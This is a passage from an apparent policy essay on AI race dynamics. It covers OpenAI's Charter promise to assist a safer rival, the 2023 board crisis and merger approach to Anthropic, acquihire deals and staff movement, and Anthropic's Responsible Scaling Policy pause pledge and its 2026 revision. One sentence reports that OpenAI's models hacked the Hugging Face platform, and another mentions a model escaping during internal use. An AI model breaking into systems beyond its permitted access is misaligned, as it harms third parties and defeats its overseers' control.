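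The closest thing to a replacement is a sentence under resilience, where Altman says he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is weaker than the Charter, since OpenAI doesn't promise to stop competing and gives no example of a trigger. It is broader in one respect, because it could apply while OpenAI was in the lead. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain what had happened to the best-known promise in the old ones.

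### The case for such a promise, and the objections

In the 2013 model of racing, the leader can't be as careful when a close follower is determined not to lose. If the follower credibly promises to stop competing, the leader can use its whole lead for safety work, and the follower's engineers can help check the system instead of trying to overtake the leader. A company can make this promise on its own, without a treaty or a law.

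The promise is also easiest to make early. A developer that doesn't yet know whether it will be ahead or behind might accept a rule that it would reject later, because the rule also protects it from a rival racing recklessly. And if OpenAI cares more about the result than about who gets the credit, it loses less by standing aside than a company that cares only about profit. Sharing the prize would reduce that loss further, and it also raises safety in the same model.

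But the promise can only slow the leader down if the leader believes it. A leader that can't predict whether OpenAI will find it "value-aligned" has to plan as though the race will continue. Vague wording was sensible in 2018, when nobody knew what the final stage would look like, but it makes the promise much less useful to the leader.

The people involved also distrust each other. Seven former leaders of OpenAI, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer listed people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, including both Amodeis (Lopatto, 2026). Altman testified that he considers himself honest. A laboratory whose founders distrust Altman is unlikely to let his staff into its most sensitive project, even as helpers.

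The promise may also have the perverse effect of giving OpenAI's management an extra reason to stay ahead if it wants to avoid standing aside, since OpenAI has to do so only when it is behind. The Charter arguably encourages this, because OpenAI also wrote in it that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and that policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. And because the promise binds only OpenAI, the leader still has little time if a third developer is close behind the two that join forces.

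The objection Altman now seems to find most important is that if the second-placed developer helps the first, one organisation may end up controlling the technology with nobody able to check it. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI's founders had felt no single person should control AGI. In a blog post in the spring of 2026, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued, as Euronews reported, for sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. This is a serious argument against a monopoly, but it also suits a company that would rather not stand aside. Whether to help a rival depends partly on which danger is worse. Several competing developers are some protection against a tyrant, but they don't help much if any of them might lose control of its system.

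### Proposals for one joint project

Others have proposed going further by putting the most dangerous work into one joint project. Their proposals differ mainly in who takes part and what happens to everyone else.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The moratorium would bind the third developer, which OpenAI's promise can't do, but the consortium would also concentrate power in the way Altman warns about. The member states would share the benefits and control the project together, so the plan depends heavily on how well they could control it. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether governments could be persuaded to agree to the moratorium.

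In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also from 2023, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues considered a more modest joint project, limited to safety research. Leading researchers would get computing power and access to advanced models, while the companies kept developing their own. The project would concentrate much less power in one place, but it would do little to slow the race and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

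A national project can have the opposite purpose. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Such a programme might end the race between American companies but worsen the one between countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would be unlikely to accept it passively and might respond with sabotage.

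The main advantage of OpenAI's promise over the larger schemes is that it doesn't need a government. But a voluntary combination still needs the consent of the people who would carry it out, as became clear in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board then had six members and full legal control of the company. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four were Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to The Verge Today (2026), these four signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday 17 November. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned.

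Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several departures left the board without a majority obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them using a form of disappearing email. The deposition transcript also shows that he did little to check some of the claims. He got most of his screenshots from Murati and didn't speak to several of the people whose experiences he described. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

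The evidence that worried directors dismissed Altman to slow AI down is weak, although people often remember it that way. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said within weeks that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety. OpenAI's summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, published in March 2024, also named a breakdown in trust as the cause and ruled out concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman was running OpenAI again by then, and the company didn't publish the full report, but the summary agrees with what Toner had said.

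Safety and trust weren't completely separate, though, because directors deciding whether a model is safe enough depend on what the chief executive tells them. McCauley testified that smaller interactions had made her really doubt whether she could trust Altman, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. OpenAI had promised to stand aside for a safer rival, but its board no longer believed it was getting reliable information about the company.

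### The approach to Anthropic

The merger talks took place on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal. According to the deposition transcript, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, followed. Sutskever remembered them expressing excitement and describing practical challenges. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The talks went on "extremely briefly" and ended, as he recalled, because of obstacles Anthropic had raised.

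Accounts differ on who made the first approach. The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* reports that OpenAI did. Sutskever first said that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, then said that Anthropic had reached out with the proposal. After the transcript came out, Toner publicly denied having set up the call, as Marketing AI Institute reported, but another director could have done so. I think the approach more likely came from OpenAI's side, because the board suddenly needed a chief executive and Sutskever had only heard about the first contact from others.

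Sutskever and Toner also remember the mood of the board differently. Sutskever thought that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner confirmed at the 2026 trial that the board had discussed a merger and having Amodei run OpenAI, but she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Press reports at the time said Amodei had turned down both the job and the merger. This is consistent with Sutskever's account, since Anthropic's leaders could have been excited about the idea on the call and still refused.

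This was nearly the reverse of the situation in the Charter, where OpenAI had promised to help a project that was ahead of it. In November 2023, GPT-4 was the leading model and Anthropic was behind. The board had just fired its chief executive and was looking for a way to keep the company going. Nobody had to decide whether Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

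In theory, merging in 2023 could have done more for safety than merging in 2026. An Anthropic model ended GPT-4's long lead a few months later, so a merger would have removed the rival that was about to catch up. The merged company might have had some time to spare, provided it kept its staff.

### Why the merger failed

Sutskever didn't know what the practical obstacles were, and no published testimony identifies them. Marketing AI Institute suggests that the investors' agreements were to blame, which is a plausible guess. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had recently agreed to put billions into Anthropic. A merger would have made three competing cloud companies partners in one laboratory, and their lawyers could hardly have agreed on terms over a weekend.

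There was also old bitterness between the two companies. Dario Amodei, who would have become OpenAI's chief executive if the 2023 approach had succeeded, had previously worked there. Sutskever recalled in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, and testified that Altman should have rejected them outright.

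OpenAI's lawyer suggested in the deposition that Toner had been too close to Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. She also raised an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever had thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point had supported removing Toner from the board. None of this proves that Toner acted on anything but her own judgement, but it shows how hard the Charter's conditions would be to apply. The directors most likely to consider a rival safety-conscious may be those who know its people well, and others will then suspect them of favouring their friends.

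Particle News' *Musk and Altman trade new blows* reports that the merger talks ended while employees were threatening to leave. The staff letter itself is unlikely to have ended the talks, since Sutskever was sure that the proposal came before Monday, the day the letter appeared. But OpenAI's executives were already resisting the board, and Anthropic's leaders could see that they might be taking over a company in revolt.

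### How the staff defeated the board

The board had expected to replace the chief executive and keep the company intact. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. But the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent.

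The remark made many employees furious, but it has some basis in the Charter. If OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and it could do that by helping others, then the company's survival can't be the highest goal. According to the deposition transcript, Sutskever accepted this in theory. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The board had given the staff no reason to think the circumstances were extreme. In its announcement, it said only that Altman hadn't been consistently candid, and gave no examples.

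On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 738 of roughly 770 employees made the threat, according to Particle News. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

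One reason for employees to sign the letter was financial. Many owned equity, and investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. A merger with a smaller company on unknown terms would have done little to reassure employees, and one purpose of the letter was to restore the company they held a stake in.

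Loyalty mattered as well, and it's impossible to say how much. Employees had worked closely with Altman and Brockman and had heard no convincing case against them. Even Sutskever, the director who had made the case for the dismissal and had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, put the company's survival first once the two conflicted. He testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity that weekend. At the trial he said he had felt a great deal of ownership of OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to Askhoma's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

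Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and perhaps a fortune, while the company carried on. Signing was far less risky if everyone could move together to a company with plenty of chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Much as in the stag hunt, each new signature made it safer for others to sign. Few employees may have wanted to work for Microsoft, but they only needed the board to believe they would go.

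The board gave in, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever voted for his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Musk's lawsuit made much of this public. KTVU's *Live updates* reported the jury's May 2026 verdict as a win for Altman's side, but the verdict concerned Musk's own claims and didn't settle who had been right in 2023.

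The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and negotiate a merger, but they could not make the staff stay. If they had signed an agreement with Anthropic that weekend and the employees had carried out their threat to leave, the merged company would have owned GPT-4's weights while most of the people who had built GPT-4 worked for Microsoft. The number of serious competitors would have stayed the same, and the new one would have been led by Altman with far more money behind it.

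## How AI companies have combined, and what happens when staff move

Microsoft never had to carry out its November 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff, but in March 2024 it hired nearly all of the 70 or so employees of Inflection, a smaller AI company with a chatbot called Pi and more than $1.5 billion from investors. They went with Inflection's leader, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who announced his move to Microsoft that month. Microsoft paid what was left of Inflection $620 million for a licence to its technology and $30 million for an agreement not to sue, but didn't buy the company (Fridman, 2026, *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*).

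Amazon, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia have since made similar deals, and there have been a few ordinary mergers and purchases. Companies made nearly all of these deals to get talent, computing power or money, and none appears to have combined with another to slow down.

### How a hiring deal works

A typical hiring deal has five steps:

1. A large company chooses a startup for its engineers and agrees with the founders who will move.
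2. Those people resign together and start work at the large company almost immediately.
3. The large company pays the startup for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can sell the same rights to others.
4. The startup uses much of the money to pay its investors.
5. The startup carries on with new managers and whoever is left, often in a different line of business. Inflection stopped concentrating on consumers and began selling to companies.

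The large company may have little use for the licence. According to *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), the fee mainly buys off investors, who might otherwise sue the founders and the board for neglecting their duties to shareholders. Inflection's early investors got back 1.5 times their money, and the later ones, who had put in far more, got 1.1 times. Investors in Adept, a startup whose founders went to Amazon, got back only the $414 million they had put in. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer generally pays shareholders in proportion to their shares, but in a hiring deal it can direct most of the reward to the people it wants. Employees who stay behind may be left with worthless shares.

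Companies accept this awkward arrangement largely because it is fast. American law requires companies to notify the government of most large acquisitions and to wait up to 30 days before completing them. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). If regulators investigate seriously, the delay averages nearly a year. But regulators have usually looked at tangible assets such as machinery and land, while most of an AI startup's value is in what its staff know. Companies have therefore behaved as though they don't have to report hiring deals.

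Fridman thinks they may be wrong about the law, because regulators can disregard a structure that exists to avoid notification, and know-how could count as an asset. In March 2026 the top antitrust official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq, an AI chip maker whose chief executive moved to Nvidia. It may fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, according to another newspaper's sources cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. A fine may not deter anyone. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million to settle claims that they had disguised a $6 billion sale to avoid notification.

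Avoiding a ban can't be the whole explanation, because regulators might well have allowed some of these deals as ordinary purchases. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the Inflection deal, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* concludes that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how may count as a merger even without other assets. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had a very small share of British chatbot use and its rivals didn't see it as much of a threat. The CMA would probably have approved a purchase too. But its deadline for a decision was six months after the announcement, and hiring the team let Microsoft put it to work in the meantime. Microsoft also avoided taking on the parts of Inflection it didn't want.

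A laboratory that wanted to help a safer rival could also use a hiring deal. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in 2023 before they knew whether the staff would accept one. In a hiring deal, the most important staff agree first and can start work at the other company within days. Nobody has yet used a hiring deal for this purpose, and it would move only staff who wanted to go.

### What drove the combinations

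The closest thing to a merger of two frontier laboratories took place inside Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014 and run it separately from its own laboratory, Google Brain. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined the two as Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that pooling their talent and computing power would speed up progress. Because Google already owned both laboratories, no independent competitor disappeared. OpenAI was in the lead at the time, so this was also a merger between followers, which can make a race more dangerous.

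The main hiring deals of 2024 and 2025 were between a large company and a startup. The terms below are the ones Fridman gives.

| Date | Companies | Payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Undisclosed | The founders and nearly two thirds of staff |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | The founders and 30 employees |
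| August 2024 | Amazon and Covariant | $380 million | The founders and about a quarter of staff |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | $14 billion, for a 49% stake | The chief executive and some top engineers |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Several key staff |

Talent was clearly the main motive in the Character.AI deal. Google paid more than twice the startup's $1 billion valuation, or over $80 million for each person who moved. Hutchinson notes that Google's AI staff told the Wall Street Journal they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed. The person Google most wanted was Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher who had quit Google. He became co-lead of its Gemini models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

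A company may also value a team because a rival would otherwise get it. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, at a valuation of $3 billion. After that deal failed, Google hired Windsurf's key staff. According to Torys, FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that companies may hire people just to keep them from competitors. There is no public evidence that Google did so, but the deal strengthened Google at the expense of a direct rival.

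In its deal with Scale AI, Meta hired staff and bought a large stake in the company, which prepares training data for other developers. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went on to lead Meta's new AI laboratory. The stake purchase also gave Scale AI's existing investors a better return than most hiring deals do.

Money and computing power played a larger part in AI mergers in 2026. In February, Elon Musk merged xAI with SpaceX. He already controlled both companies, so the merger didn't remove a competitor, but it gave xAI a much richer parent to fund its expensive research. SpaceX's accounts for 2025, restated to include xAI, show a net loss of $4.94 billion and capital spending of $20.7 billion, most of it on AI, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*.

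In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. Cursor had relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also competed with it for customers. The purchase gave Cursor access to SpaceX's large stock of chips. SpaceX's AI division, which had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff, gained a team that knew how to sell to programmers. The two companies had released a joint model, Grok 4.5, before the deal closed. SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with rivals including Anthropic and Google, but Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that it has also been renting computing power to both.

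In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models had hacked in July. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* puts the price at about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees. Hugging Face had turned down an earlier offer from Nvidia, reportedly of around $500 million, in order to stay independent, but this time it approached Nvidia. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it needed more resources and greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. The hack doesn't seem to have been the reason for the sale. On 4 December the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).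 Hugging Face distributes other companies' models and has never been a frontier developer, so the sale doesn't change the number of frontier developers.

There appear to be no public reports of merger talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from the failed approach of 2023 to early December 2026. The talks the three held in September 2026 were about coordinating on safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Merger talks may have taken place in private, but the brief approach of 2023 reached the press within days, so long negotiations would probably have leaked.

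### Staff movement and the size of a lead

Researchers who change jobs can't lawfully take code or model weights with them, but what they remember can save their new employer months of trial and error. A follower that hires from the leader is likely to catch up faster, which leaves the leader less time for safety work. If the leader hires from a follower, the lead may grow. Useful knowledge about safety also spreads when researchers move.

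Figures from 2025 show staff moving mostly towards Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to one. Of the people hired between 2021 and early 2023, Anthropic had kept 80% two years later, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%, according to SignalFire data cited in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

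The difference between Anthropic's and DeepMind's retention is too small to mean much, and Anthropic was so young that few of its staff had had time to leave. The transfer ratios may also exaggerate Anthropic's appeal. If they compare numbers of people, a company with five times as many engineers as another would lose five people to it for each one it gained, even if everyone were equally likely to move. SignalFire says that some of the imbalance was expected because DeepMind's team was larger and had served longer.

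A newer analysis by the data company Zeki covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki used public information gathered in August 2026, so it may have missed some staff, and it left out managers and executives. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

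Zeki also reports what it calls a net loss of expertise in large language models and related systems, because 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in them and only 15.6% of its joiners did. But if two people join for each one who leaves, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists in every 100 departures and gain about 31 from the 200 arrivals. So it may have more of them than before, though the new ones may be less experienced.

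Some of the losses were important. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move to OpenAI. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other well-known researchers to found a startup, Discovery Loop. Even so, Google had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index by late October. Google may have done much of the work on that model before they left, so the effects of losing them could appear later. Its ranking still suggests that a large company with plenty of chips and money can lose famous researchers without quickly falling behind.

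A company can keep its research secret to stop knowledge from spreading, but this can drive researchers away. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and embargoed some of the most commercially sensitive ones for six months. Zeki's researchers think this made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that staff hired before 2023 had expected to work in a research laboratory and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google.

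Competition over pay became extreme in 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new laboratory. Researchers negotiated packages of as much as $250 million, according to press reports that Fridman cites. Meta also reportedly offered some of them a guaranteed number of chips for their own research. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match the offers because this would be unfair to equally talented engineers Meta hadn't approached. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that Meta gained two engineers for each one it lost over a year. But in late 2026 its models were still behind those of the three leaders.

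A developer that paused would keep its chips and model weights, but it could lose researchers in the same way, to companies that were still training. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the recent departures were due to large cash offers, sinking morale, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and frustration over Google's place in the race. If researchers leave a company because it is behind, a developer that lost its lead by pausing could also lose some of the people it would need to regain it. But a pause might also attract researchers who worry about safety, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

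### Founders who leave over safety

Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety dispute creating a new competitor. Dario Amodei, who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left in 2020 over the company's approach to safety and co-founded Anthropic the next year. By 2026 investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, more than OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*.

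After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever also co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This should reduce the pressure to release products quickly, but the company still has to raise money and compete for researchers. It wasn't among the leading developers in the late-2026 rankings.

Most new laboratories don't catch up with the leading ones. Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, later founded Thinking Machines and raised about $2 billion. In January 2026 several researchers left the company, some for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) saw the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new laboratories to compete with established ones. People who leave a laboratory over safety can join an existing rival, which strengthens it immediately, or found a company that will probably stay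 small but might become another Anthropic.

### Whether recruiting can spread safer practice

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends partly on recruiting. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice, X. He asks these candidates, when they accept, to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

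This is plausible. Few people know how to build a frontier model, so a company that keeps losing them has good reason to find out why, and copying a safety practice may be cheaper than raising everyone's pay. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a rival that confirms it. DeepMind staff didn't mention safety among the reasons they gave Nolan, but those were mainly reasons for leaving, and the same people may have had other reasons for choosing Anthropic.

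Rivals have copied Anthropic at least once. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access close to that of an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But Amodei made the proposal in a widely read essay, so competition for recruits may have had nothing to do with Altman's promise. OpenAI could also let evaluators in without giving up much of its competitive position. If Anthropic instead delayed a training run, a rival that copied it would lose weeks of progress, and one that didn't might gain the lead. Recruits would need to care a great deal about the delay for the hiring advantage to make up for that loss.

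The main objection is that Anthropic's recruits also make its models better, which speeds up the race, as Amodei admits. Anthropic ended GPT-4's long lead, which supports the objection. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have had more time for safety work, although Google would still have been trying to catch up.

In Gan's illustrative figures, a third laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If Anthropic is the third, the good practices it spreads would have to cut that risk by nearly a third just to offset its presence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because if its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have helped OpenAI go faster, and OpenAI would have had one less safety-minded rival to lose recruits to. Still, a few copied practices are unlikely to be enough unless they change how the companies train and release their most dangerous models.

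### The number of competitors at the front

Consolidation hasn't reduced the number of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already among the leading developers in 2023, and they held the top places in late 2026. Google merged its two laboratories, but they had never been independent rivals. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI largely stopped developing general models, but none of them had led the field. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models that compete with those of the three leaders, and both Chinese companies mostly hire from a different pool of researchers.

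The hiring deals may have prevented new competitors from emerging. Fridman argues that researchers will be less willing to join a startup if its founders may leave for a large company and take only a few chosen staff with them. That would protect the leading companies. The Inflection case is weak evidence for this, since the CMA thought Inflection would have struggled to win customers anyway. Losing a startup with better prospects would hurt competition more, though in most models of racing, having fewer competitors is also safer.

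Ownership ties could make the leading developers somewhat less hostile to each other without a merger. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains something even if Anthropic wins and has less reason to cut corners to overtake it. But Google owns only a minority stake in Anthropic, while it owns all of Gemini, and it has kept releasing new models rapidly.

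## Anthropic's pledge to pause alone, and its withdrawal in 2026

A company can stop its own work without the outside consent that a merger or hiring deal requires. From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed to doing so if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. In such a framework, a developer publishes the safeguards that a model needs at each level of dangerous capability.

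### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It based these on the biosafety levels that the American government uses for dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None |
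| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous ability, such as information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level ability to act autonomously | Security that should stop criminals from stealing the weights, and no release until thorough testing finds no risk of catastrophe |
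| ASL-4 and above | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Some of the safeguards dealt with the danger of merely having a model, since thieves might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Anthropic promised to have these in place before training a model that needed them. Other safeguards dealt with how customers and staff used the model, and Anthropic promised to have those in place before deployment.

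Anthropic therefore pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. It defined scaling as any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so postponing pretraining while making an existing model more capable with RL would not have satisfied the pledge.

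Under the pledge, Anthropic would test a model for warning signs during training. If the model was about to reach ASL-3 while the company's security was still at ASL-2, training would stop until the security caught up. The pause had no maximum length and did not depend on what rivals were doing. Anyone at Anthropic who wanted the next model therefore had a reason to help finish the safeguards.

Anthropic considered its rivals when it wrote the pledge. It measured a model's danger against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI. It explained in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because such reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's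 most notable aspect.

### How the pledge fared until 2026

Anthropic appears never to have paused under the pledge. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone at a reasonable cost. To meet the standard, it developed better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The pledge therefore seems to have given Anthropic an incentive to improve its safeguards, but the company never faced a situation in which the pledge required it to pause.

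Anthropic also loosened some details. In 2024 it admitted that its latest round of tests had been three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) dropped the promise to define the tests for each level before building models of the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic lowered that level's security requirement just as it came due, so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued, perhaps rightly, that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees.

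These changes left the main promise in place. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, withdrew the company's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It also withdrew the promise to pause until Anthropic had done so. Anthropic now has one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

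The lists differ most for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, central records of its AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave.

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on its competitors:

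- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and will delay for as long as that takes.
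- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

So Anthropic has no obligation to pause if it has no significant lead and even one of these competitors is careless. This could easily be the normal situation, since most leads are short. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

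"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. In version 3.0, Anthropic applied it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. A model that helped people design a new biological weapon, but couldn't do AI research this well, wouldn't trigger either commitment to delay.

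METR's estimate that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's research measures something different from Anthropic's threshold, though it sounds close to it. The threshold is met only if overall progress doubles and is also twice as fast as in any earlier sustained period without much help from AI. If research were getting harder for other reasons, the threshold might not be met even if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise have been.

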